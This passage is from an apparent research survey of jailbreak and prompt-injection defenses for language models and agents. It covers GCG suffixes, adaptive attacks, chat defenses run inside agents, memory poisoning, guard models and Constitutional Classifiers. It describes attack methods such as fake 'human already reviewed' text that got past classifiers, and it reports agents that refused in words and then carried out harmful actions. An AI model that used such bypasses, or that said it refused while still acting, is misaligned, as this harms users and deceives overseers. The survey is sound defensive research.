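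For code, a defender could make changes that preserve syntax and behavior but would disrupt an optimized string, such as renaming local variables or altering the layout. These changes suit an agent that only has to explain the code. An agent that edits the code must transfer its edits to the original file, where the names and line numbers are different. The result from *CodeAttack* also suggests that rewording does little when the harmful request is expressed by what the code is supposed to do.

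Jain and colleagues suggested that chat systems rewrite only the inputs that a perplexity filter flags. This works less well in an agent, because the filter wrongly flags hashes, keys and encoded data, which rewriting damages most.

Voting over proposed actions suits agents better than voting over replies. The agent would read several altered versions of its input, propose a tool call for each, and run only the call proposed for most versions, since running them all could send the same email repeatedly. It is hard to tell when two proposals agree. Refusals are easy to distinguish from compliant replies, but two sensible proposals may open different files first, and proposals based on garbled paths may all differ. Comparing only the type of action avoids this problem but would miss an injection that changes the recipient of an email the user did want to send. The extra computation is manageable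 if the agent votes only before consequential steps. With ten copies at 12 of 300 steps, a run would take 408 model calls instead of 3,000.

A more promising approach is to use the altered copies only as a test and let the agent work from the original. Robey and colleagues tried something similar, having the model answer the unperturbed prompt if the vote found no jailbreak. The model then followed instructions as well as it did undefended, and they report similar protection against GCG and PAIR. But the rule as they describe it seems to let through a suffix that fails on every perturbed copy, because the vote then finds no jailbreak and the model answers the original with the suffix intact. It would be safer to compare the model's responses to the original and to the copies. If it complies with the original but refuses most of the copies, the prompt probably contains a brittle attack.

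Shi and colleagues had the most success with a separate model that judges whether the agent's proposed action is plausible given the user's request. It doesn't see the retrieved text or rewrite anything. No injection got past it more than 3% of the time, even after adaptation. It could still miss an injection that redirects an action the user asked for, such as forwarding work emails to the wrong address. An attacker might also plant instructions for the checking model in the tool call, so Shi and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the call before the model reads it. The paraphrase can lose a path or a key without breaking the task, because the software runs the original call.

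## Adversarial suffixes as the standard test in defense papers

GCG was an obvious attack to test against in 2023. It was new and worked on many models, and researchers had designed defenses such as SmoothLLM largely to stop it. New defense papers still used GCG and its variants as their main test in 2026, although readable jailbreaks had been getting past the same kinds of defense from the start.

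### How common the suffix test still is

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract the attacks mentioned in 932 security papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. GCG appeared in 376 of them (about 40%), more than any other attack, and went by 29 different names. AutoDAN, another automated attack, appeared in 259.

These figures count references to GCG, so a paper that mentions it in passing counts as much as one that runs it. The papers also came from a database that focuses on attacks and vulnerabilities. The figures therefore show how well known GCG is, but not what share of defense papers rely on it.

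*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats GCG as the representative token-level attack. Researchers also keep publishing improved versions of GCG, including *Mask-GCG* (2025), *SlotGCG* (2026) and *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026). *Mask-GCG* tests its method on two sizes of Llama 2 and on Vicuna, all models from 2023, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and judges the responses by keyword search.

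Some defense papers also still test against fixed lists of handwritten jailbreaks. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies six well-known templates to each of 520 AdvBench requests, so its 3,120 prompts cover only six attacks.

### A suffix defense from 2026

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense against suffix attacks only. It gives the model extra training so that automated suffix searches tend to get stuck or to produce suffixes containing rare "trap" tokens that the provider can recognize.

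Du and colleagues tested it with five suffix attacks on three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The abstract gives an average attack success rate below 0.01%, but the results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. The lower figure can hardly be right, since a single success in 1,500 attempts would be 0.07%.

Even the 1% depends on an unusual definition of success. Du and colleagues count an attack as defeated if the reply is harmless or if the prompt contains a trap token, even when the reply is harmful. The attacks got harmful replies in 124 attempts, about 8% of the total, but 109 of those count as defeated. One attack, Transfer, got harmful replies in 91 of 300 attempts and has a reported success rate of zero.

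Tracing an attack has some value because a provider could block prompts that contain trap tokens or ban the users who send them. But the rule for setting the threshold could let up to a fifth of ordinary prompts count as traceable too, and tracing doesn't stop an attacker who runs the model on their own computer.

The test also did little to distinguish good defenses from each other. Without any defense, GCG succeeded on 71% of requests with Vicuna and 28% with Qwen 2.5, but only 7% with Llama 3. Two existing guard models (separate models that label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe) kept the average across all five attacks at 1% or less, without the benefit of the tracing rule. TrapSuffix's real advantage was that it added almost no delay and used 16 MB of memory, while the guard models took 2 to 12 seconds per check and used 16 to 29 GB. That would matter a great deal in an agent that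 needs hundreds of checks, but only if the defense also stops attacks that don't use suffixes, which Du and colleagues did not test.

TrapSuffix also tested adaptive attacks. In one experiment, the attacker knew some or all of the trap tokens and avoided them, and none of the attacks on 25 requests succeeded. With a sample that small, the true success rate could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence). All the adaptive tests used GCG on Qwen, where the defense had already reduced the attack's success rate to zero. An adaptive version of the Transfer attack would have been more informative.

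### The case against the suffix test

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the security researcher Javier Rando complained that jailbreaks had become "a new ImageNet competition". ImageNet is a collection of labeled images, and research groups competed for years to recognize the objects in it slightly more accurately. The typical bad paper he describes takes a method known to work on some models and shows that a variant works 5% better.

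*TAO-Attack* (2026) comes close to this description. It compares a new suffix search with an earlier improvement on GCG. Against a defense called RPO, the new search succeeds 92% of the time, compared with 86% for the earlier method. Other attacks had already beaten RPO 98% of the time in a 2025 retest.

Rando argued that a jailbreak paper should find a new vulnerability in a system that its developers consider robust, or study new kinds of systems, such as agents. He also pointed out that researchers who evaluate defenses still use the original GCG and ignore its slightly better successors, so the successors contribute little even as tests.

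*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) gives a more basic reason for doubting these tests. Earlier research mostly studied attacks on image classifiers, in which an attacker could change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Researchers could agree on what counted as an attack and whether it had worked, and automated searches found stronger attacks than people could. Even so, they made little progress on that problem in a decade.

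Jailbreaks are harder to define, because there is no formal definition of a harmful reply and no natural limit on what an attacker may write. They are harder to solve, because a defender can't search automatically for the worst input. The best attacks often come from people, who use personas, long conversations or social engineering. Defenses are also harder to evaluate, partly because another language model usually scores the replies. If a defense screens replies with the same model that later scores them, the defense will get a perfect score whatever it lets through. Companies also update their closed models without notice, so nobody can repeat an experiment on them.

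Suffix attacks probably appeal to researchers because they are defined almost as precisely as adversarial attacks on images. The request stays fixed, the suffix has a set length, and the search has a number to minimize. But a real attacker has no reason to accept those limits, so a low success rate for GCG is weak evidence about the worst case.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested how much difference this makes in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Nasr and Carlini both also co-wrote the original GCG paper. The team chose 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which work by adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on attacks, screening text with a classifier or relying on a secret. They largely kept each defense's original evaluation but replaced the attacks with adaptive ones, some automated and some from a competition with more than 500 human participants.

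Most of the 12 defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defenses that emphasize the user's instructions had let through as few as 1% of the fixed injections in a standard benchmark, and the adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a classifier, held up somewhat better, with adaptive attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

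Attackers did better when they knew how the defense worked. MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares its tool calls, failed 76% of the time against an automated attack that had no information about it, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. Human participants did better than the automated search. Together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the search succeeded in 69%.

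Nasr and colleagues object to running GCG unchanged, or with little computing power, against a defense it was never meant to beat, though not to GCG itself. They consider such testing worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier.

Nasr and colleagues' results have limits. The attackers had large amounts of computing power, and the experiment was not designed to measure how hard each defense was to break. The 12 success rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues also think classifiers are worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks. Their experiment shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of robustness, but some of these defenses may still stop most ordinary misuse.

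*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) provides some evidence of what ordinary misuse looks like. It analyzes prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers running tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. According to IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Talos found no sophisticated encoding or tricks. Usually the attackers just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. A suffix filter would have been irrelevant to these attacks, although more careful attackers may not leave their logs where Talos can find them.

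### Why researchers keep the old test

The suffix test takes few resources to run. GCG's code is public, and it works on small open models that fit on a university's hardware. JailbreakBench also published ready-made attack prompts, so a researcher can test a defense without running GCG, and results to compare a new defense against. In one of its tables, Chao and colleagues report that GCG prompts prepared against undefended models got past a perplexity filter 3% of the time on Vicuna, 1% on Llama 2 and never on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

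*Graph of Attacks* (2025) is unusually open about such choices. It uses a 50-request subset of AdvBench because GCG is one of its baselines, earlier papers also used a subset, and generating new GCG prompts for the full set would have taken too many resources. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the search settings to make the computation feasible, and its smallest model has only half a billion parameters. These decisions are reasonable for a group with a small budget, but using fewer resources for an attack usually weakens it, which makes any defense look better.

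Peer review probably adds to the pressure. A reviewer can ask for a GCG comparison in one sentence, and the authors can supply it in a known format. An adaptive attack has to be designed for each defense, and there is no agreed standard for how hard the authors must try. They also have a reason to stop early, since a successful attack could get their paper rejected. Some of Rando's colleagues told him that reviewers should take more responsibility for judging which work matters, because researchers tend to overrate their own. Testing with people avoids some of these problems, but it is expensive.

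### What suffix attacks are still good for

Rando also reports that colleagues think incremental papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge. He largely agrees, though he would prefer those people to work on more promising problems. A stronger argument for suffix attacks is that they are reproducible and easy to modify, so other researchers can use them to check a defense after publication.

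JBShield is a defense that reads the main model's internal activations and flags a prompt if it finds both a sign of harmful content and a sign of a jailbreak. GCG reportedly succeeded against it 0% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, even when JBShield's developers changed GCG's objective to target the two signals. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) combined GCG with PAIR, the method for writing readable jailbreaks, and got past JBShield 37% of the time on Vicuna, but never on Llama 2 or Llama 3.

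A test on the Llama models alone would have suggested that JBShield was secure. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, then adapted GCG to the detector more thoroughly. Their attack succeeded 46% of the time on average against Llama 3 across five configurations, and 53% in the strongest. GCG exposed the flaw only after this adaptation, and the developers' own adaptive test had missed it, which is a reason to be cautious about TrapSuffix's zero as well. Derya and Sunar also built a replacement for JBShield. In their own adaptive tests, the best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation, but that result also needs checking by outside researchers who try to break the defense.

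Suffix searches are also realistic for models with public parameters. An attacker can download such a model and try as many suffixes as they like without alerting a provider. However, as Rando and colleagues note, someone with that access can also retrain the model, which makes a suffix unnecessary. Suffixes seem most relevant when the attacker knows which model is in use but doesn't control the deployed copy, for instance when a company builds an email agent on an open model and an outsider sends it a message.

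It is less clear whether suffixes found on small open models still work on the strongest closed ones. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) is a podcast interview with Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon professor who runs the security company Gray Swan AI. The written summary mentions jailbreaks found on small open models "that transferred straight to frontier systems", but does not specify the models, methods or dates. Fredrikson co-wrote the GCG paper, so he may have been describing the transfer to commercial chatbots that it reported in 2023. The summary is therefore not good evidence that suffixes transfer to the models of 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests a wide range of models, cautions that attacks optimized against one model or family do not always transfer to others.

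Suffixes are useful for studying models even when they don't transfer. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) uses them to study how a few tokens can dominate a model's processing of a prompt. Derya and Sunar built their new detector on the related finding that GCG suffixes suppress an internal signal that leads models to refuse.

All this supports keeping GCG as a quick check that can rule out a bad defense, but not treating a good GCG score as the main evidence that a defense works.

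### What a defense paper would have to show now

Attacks used to test a defense should first work on the undefended model. By 2026 GCG could fail every time against an undefended model, leaving a defense nothing to improve. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) deals with this by grouping similar attacks, measuring each one on the target models and keeping the effective ones. The opposite mistake is to score a model with attacks that were tuned on it, which makes it look unusually weak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* has a rule that excludes any model used to create the attacks or choose their settings. Its developers nevertheless scored one model they had also used to compare attack settings, and warn that its result may be biased.

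The paper would then need attacks built by people who know exactly how the defense works. Nasr and colleagues advise authors to spend time trying to break their own defense by hand, since they know its weak points best, and to release code that makes it easy for others to try. They think no experiment can prove a defense robust, and that researchers can at most make a serious attempt to break it and fail.

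Results also need a stated budget. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting how many harmful requests an attacker can get answered within a given number of attempts, as well as the success rate per attempt. Suppose a defense cuts the rate for one request from 50% to 2%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

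The same paper warns that a defense may stop two techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, so a list of attacks it has stopped is not enough to show that the defense is robust.

Human attackers' effort can be measured in working time. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute took less than six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. A defense that raised this to six weeks would be a large improvement, even if the final attack success rate were the same.

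The judge should be independent of the defense, and people should check a sample of its decisions. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. The paper should also report the over-refusal rate and the cost. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* discards combinations of defenses that reduce the model's usefulness too much before testing the rest against attacks.

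A defense meant for agents needs tests of both what the agent writes and what it does, but the standard benchmarks test these separately. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique. HarmBench covered only attacks that aim at harmful output, while two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered only planted instructions that misuse tools or steal data. The three had no combination in common and together covered at most six. Iyer and colleagues also checked three other benchmarks, and none of the six tests whether instructions planted in a web page or file can get a model to write harmful content that its safety training forbids. Researchers who want to test for that have to write their own cases.

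## Sixteen chat defenses run inside one agent

A few studies have compared how the same models respond to harmful requests in chat and as agents. The best-known date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, but they showed that a model could refuse a request in chat and carry out much the same request as an agent.

### Refusals in chat and as an agent

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, each with a matching chat request. In one pair, the chat user asks for an email that would persuade someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser agent has to write the email to a particular address. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The gap was much smaller for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, whose agents attempted 11% and 10%.

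Neither giving the chat models tools nor putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request explained the gap, though the web page may explain it for Gemini, which complied more often with the page included. Kumar, Lau and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training included too few agent tasks. They also found that some agents refused in words and then acted anyway. One GPT-4o agent apologized that it couldn't help with a search about smuggling cash, then started to click the search button.

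*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) is a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the agent must find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. Scoring depends mostly on fixed checks of what the agent did, such as whether it emailed the right address, so a completed task still counts if the agent apologizes at the end.

They also wrote chat versions of many of the tasks. GPT-4o refused 73% of the requests in chat and 50% as an agent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95% and 89%. The paper says the comparison covers 76 tasks, but all its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 44. If 44 is the real number, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap is only three requests. That gap was much larger under a jailbreak template, where the model refused 73% in chat and 30% as an agent. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent than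 in chat.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reviewed 274 papers and also concluded that a model's safety training does not fully carry over to agents. This finding does not show how much defenses designed for chat can help.

### Mia and colleagues' experiment

In a September 2026 report, Mia and colleagues tested 16 chat defenses in the same agent, which had tools, a memory and a retrieval system. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, chose the tools in every run. Either the same model or Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model from Meta, wrote the final reply.

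They ran three kinds of test:

- XSTest has 200 plainly harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. The harmless prompts measure over-refusal and the quality of the replies.
- For jailbreaks, they applied nine attacks to the first 50 requests in AdvBench, with Llama writing the replies. The attacks included GCG and PAIR.
- For attacks on the agent's other parts, they used AgentHarm with three newer methods. TRACE mainly targets planning, MINJA plants false records in memory, and AgenticRed evolves jailbreak prompts automatically. They tested only four of the defenses here, again with Llama.

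GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply gave meaningful help with the harmful request, and people also checked the results for the nine jailbreaks. For harmless prompts, partial refusals counted as refusals. In the AgentHarm tests, the judge also rated the agent's plans, memory and tool use.

### Results on single prompts

SmoothLLM, which queries the model with several altered copies of a prompt, raised Qwen's average response time from 72 to 825 seconds. Almost all the extra time went into the final reply, which took 13 times as long. Llama's final replies took 12 times as long, but that added only 45 seconds, because they normally took about 4 seconds, compared with 63 for Qwen's. Qwen writes about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per prompt, so methods that repeat the whole reply are especially slow with reasoning models.

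SmoothLLM also made the agent less safe on plainly harmful requests, and so did paraphrasing. Qwen gave harmful help on 3.7% of these requests with no defense, 11.5% with SmoothLLM and 10.4% with paraphrasing. Both defenses raised the rate for Llama too. Altering a request may sometimes remove the words that would have made the model refuse.

The table shows results for Llama with no defense and with eight of the 16 defenses.

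| Defense | Average success of nine jailbreaks | Harmful help on plain requests | Over-refusal | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 14 s |
| Paraphrasing | 0.7% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 41 s |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 59 s |
| Erase-and-check | 21.1% | 0% | 46.8% | 19 s |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 2.0% | 22.0% | 15 s |
| Self-Eval | 17.8% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 14 s |
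| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 16 s |
| JBShield | 3.6% | 0% | 87.6% | 11 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 14 s |

Among the defenses that let the agent answer most harmless prompts, paraphrasing was the most effective against jailbreaks. Only 3 of 450 attempts succeeded. But the agent refused a third of the harmless prompts, and its average score for relevance, quality and helpfulness fell from 76% to 47%.

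SafeProbing has the best balance of safety, over-refusal and speed in the table. It monitors the model's internal signals while the model writes, and switches to a fixed refusal if it detects harmful content. It stopped most jailbreaks without increasing over-refusal, and added only two seconds to the response time. With Qwen, however, it nearly doubled the response time and raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 7.6%. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that builds an agent on someone else's closed model can't use it.

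Self-Reminder, which adds a short safety reminder to the prompt, looked best with Qwen. It cut harmful replies to plain requests from 3.67% to 1.01% and added no delay, but that is a drop from about seven replies to about two, which could be due to chance. With Llama, the reminder stopped most jailbreaks, but it prevented only one harmful reply to a plain request and caused 35 more refusals of harmless prompts.

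Andriushchenko and colleagues had tried something similar in 2024 by instructing agents to refuse malicious or illegal requests. Under the jailbreak template, the instruction cut GPT-4o's average score on harmful tasks from 73% to 10% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 69% to 29%. Mistral Large 2's score barely changed, from 81% to 80%. A reminder like this takes almost no effort to try, but a developer has to test it on the model they plan to use.

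GCG failed in all 50 attempts against the undefended Llama agent, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. It succeeded once with SmoothLLM switched on. Kumar, Lau and colleagues had more success with a single GCG suffix made on small models. They tried it on the tasks that each of eight browser agents had refused, and every agent then attempted between 3 and 18 more of the 100 tasks. The studies used different models, suffixes and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other.

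Jailbreaks that rely on readable text or on code worked much better than GCG. AutoDAN succeeded 76% of the time against the undefended agent, and CodeChameleon, which hides a request in code, 62%.

Mia and colleagues also combined security, usefulness and speed into one score. Having no defense ranked second for Llama and third for Qwen. But the score uses only XSTest, where the harmful requests are plain and the models refuse nearly all of them even without a defense. It doesn't measure whether a defense stops jailbreaks, so the ranking is not a good reason to leave an agent undefended.

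### Safe replies and unsafe plans

The most important results come from the three attacks on AgentHarm tasks. Self-Eval, in which a model evaluates the final reply, reduced the attack success rate to zero in all three cases. By the usual chat measure, it was a perfect defense. But the judge's ratings of the agent's plans and memory hardly improved:

| Attack | Harmful final replies, no defense | Harmful final replies, Self-Eval | Unsafe component, no defense | Unsafe component, Self-Eval |
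|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 11.5% | 0% | 91.5% of plans | 93.6% of plans |
| MINJA | 17.3% | 0% | 93.2% of memory | 95.7% of memory |
| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 0% | 35.1% of plans | 26.1% of plans |

TRACE shows the difference between plans and replies most clearly. With no attack, 26% of the agent's plans were unsafe and 13.5% of its final replies were harmful. Under TRACE, 91.5% of the plans were unsafe but slightly fewer than 13.5% of the replies were harmful, so a tester who read only the replies would have concluded that TRACE didn't work.

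With MINJA, the agent retrieved the planted records whichever defense was on. Self-Eval blocked the harmful replies but left the records in place, where they could affect later sessions.

An agent acts before it writes its final reply, so a check on that reply comes too late to stop the action. In the passport task, the agent emails the forger and then reports to the user. If the check blocks the report, the email has already been sent. The browser agents had the same problem when they apologized in text but continued to take unsafe actions.

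However, the agent may write an unsafe plan and never carry it out. The ratings of tool use don't show how often that happened, because even without an attack, the judge rated 75% of the agent's task-related tool interactions and 94% of its search inputs as unsafe. All the tasks are harmful, so searching for what the user asked about may have counted as unsafe. The paper also labels the benchmark "AgentHarm-chat", which suggests that these were the chat versions of the tasks, which don't require tools. If so, the experiment shows that checking the final reply misses unsafe plans and memories, but it doesn't show how much damage the agent would have done.

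The placement of the defenses also partly explains the result. On XSTest, the agent took about nine seconds to choose its tools with any of the defenses on, even SmoothLLM, so the defenses seem to have acted only on the final reply. A defense placed there can't improve a plan the agent has already made. It might do better if it checked the plan or each tool call, as in the Gemini experiment where a separate model judged proposed actions, but Mia and colleagues didn't test that. Shahriar and colleagues found that most agent defenses still act before the model starts computing, and that relatively few monitor what happens afterward.

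Self-Eval was also slow in these tests. It raised the average time per task from 122 to 503 seconds under TRACE and from 33 to 104 seconds under MINJA, although it had added less than a second on XSTest. TRACE revises its attack in response to feedback, so blocking its attempts may have made it try more times, but that wouldn't obviously explain the delay under MINJA.

### Weaknesses of the study

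The models have only 4 and 8 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and may resist more of the attacks or carry out a harmful plan more competently. The best defense differed even between these two small models, so there's little reason to expect the rankings to hold for much larger ones.

The samples are also small. Each attack on AdvBench used 50 requests, so one success changes its rate by two percentage points. The success rates in the AgentHarm tests are all consistent with a total of 52 tasks. Under AgenticRed, Self-Eval cut harmful final replies from 13 to none, a drop too large to be chance. But the slight fall in harmful replies under TRACE was a single task, and the slight rise in unsafe plans with Self-Eval on apparently was too.

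Some percentages also seem to have different denominators. AgenticRed raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 35.1%. If each task produced at most one plan, these figures must be 13 unsafe plans out of 50 and 13 out of 37, which would mean the attack reduced the total number of plans without producing more unsafe ones.

None of the attacks was designed to beat a particular defense, so paraphrasing's 0.7% is probably too optimistic. Adaptive attacks got past paraphrasing easily in the Gemini tests. Self-Eval's result is probably too optimistic as well, because an attacker who knows that a model will evaluate the reply can try to produce one that looks harmless.

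Prompt Guard, a classifier that screens prompts, blocked every attack and every harmless prompt in XSTest with both models. Its developers are unlikely to have released a classifier that blocks everything, so the cause may be the configuration. Mia and colleagues don't give the version or threshold they used. Another defense, Robust Aligned, also refused all the harmless prompts but let through 24% of the CodeChameleon attacks, which would be strange if it were merely too strict. Neither result is good evidence of how the defense would perform when properly set up.

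The token counts also have problems. Self-Reminder and Self-Eval have the same average token counts with Qwen to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. SmoothLLM took 11 times as long as no defense but reportedly used only 29% more tokens, so the count probably leaves out most of the altered copies of the prompt. Response times are a better measure of overhead.

The biggest gap is in how usefulness was measured. XSTest uses single prompts, and many of its harmless ones contain alarming words, so its over-refusal rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. It also can't test whether a defense makes an agent lose a file path, skip a step or stop halfway through a long task. AgentHarm already includes a harmless version of each of its tasks, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate instead of ordering a fake one. GPT-4o scored about 90% on the harmless versions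 with no defense. Running them with each of the 16 defenses would show how much useful work the agent could still do.

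## From prompt classifiers to classifiers that read the whole exchange

Unlike perplexity filters and random rewriting, guard models classify text by its meaning, so they can catch a fluent harmful request as well as one with an adversarial suffix. Anthropic first used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, but found that attackers could exploit this separation. In January 2026, it described a system that judges the prompt and reply together and uses much less compute.

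### How a guard model works

Meta's Llama Guard is an early example. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) began with a taxonomy, a list of kinds of harm with a description of each. Its six categories were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

For labeled examples, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness, and had one of Meta's models write a mix of compliant replies and refusals. Meta's red team labeled the 13,997 prompts and their replies separately, marking each as safe or unsafe and assigning it a category. They trained a small Llama 2 model on three quarters of the examples and kept the rest for testing.

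The result is still a language model. Its input is the list of categories and a conversation, and its output starts with the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word serves as a score:

$$s(x) = P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{categories}, x).$$

A provider chooses a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it. False alarms matter a lot because most users are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A guard model that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones will flag about 40 harmless requests in 10,000, and usually the harmful one, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would lower the number of harmless requests flagged to about five.

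Because the list of categories is part of the input, a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. To teach the model to follow the list, Inan and colleagues took some unsafe examples, deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe".

The Llama Guard paper measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that are flagged, across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. On the paper's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for replies, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. That comparison favors Llama Guard, which was trained on the taxonomy used in the test set. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that neither system was trained on, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service scored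 0.588.

Llama Guard uses different instructions for classifying prompts and replies. In one example, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives an unsafe reply suggesting stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard also gets the user's message when it classifies the reply, so the idea of reading both sides of an exchange dates back to at least 2023.

### Detecting harm and detecting injections

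Llama Guard looks for harmful subjects. Prompt Guard, a much smaller classifier that Meta released in 2024, looks for signs of an attack, such as text telling a model to ignore its instructions. (It is the classifier that blocked every prompt, harmless or not, in Mia and colleagues' experiment.)

Detecting harmful content and detecting prompt injections are different tasks, and a classifier for one can be useless for the other. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" fits no category in a harm taxonomy, even when it is a prompt injection from a web page. Conversely, a plain request for instructions to make a weapon contains no trick for an injection detector to find. An agent therefore needs a harm classifier for the user's requests and the model's output, and an injection detector for the text it retrieves.

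A guard model that is a language model can also be vulnerable to prompt injection, as Inan and colleagues warned about Llama Guard. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers later got past early versions of the company's classifiers by injecting text that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic has since fixed this.

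### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Llama Guard puts chemical and biological weapons in the same category as guns, and only 166 of its 13,997 prompts belonged to that category. A company worried mainly about chemical and biological weapons needs far more examples, including harmless ones that closely resemble harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used language models to write such examples.

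Their starting point was a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a more recent guard model built in a similar way, explains why the permitted side matters. A category such as "cyber abuse" covers both attacks and legitimate discussion of attacks, so a taxonomy can sort examples by subject without specifying which ones are permitted.

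Sharma and colleagues gave the constitution to a model without safety training, which wrote requests in every category and then harmful and harmless replies to them. They translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invented new attacks. They also added a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, developers can change the constitution and generate new training data without having people label thousands of examples again.

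The system had two classifiers:

- The input classifier read the prompt. Besides harmful requests, it learned to block prompts that tried to set up a code for the reply.
- The output classifier read only the reply, and after each token estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the reply in the middle. This lets a chatbot show its text as the model writes it, without waiting for a check of the whole reply.

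Two sets of results are often quoted together, but they come from different versions.

For the human test, Sharma and colleagues used a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten of their target questions. About 183 people actively took part and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy.

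Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a jailbreak that works on only some questions also reveals a gap. Nine reports passed the half-detail mark on more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that a dangerous scientific process has many steps and a non-expert needs help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the others, the chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step process is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This argument is reasonable when the attacker is a novice who depends on the model for everything, but weaker when the attacker already knows most of the steps or can keep retrying the ones that fail.

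Many of the successful reports also relied more on weaknesses in the grading than in the classifiers. The grader compared each answer with a list of expected details, and participants scored well by getting very long answers or by rewording questions to seem harmless. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

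The better-known figures for added computation and refusals come from a later, more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the resulting classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

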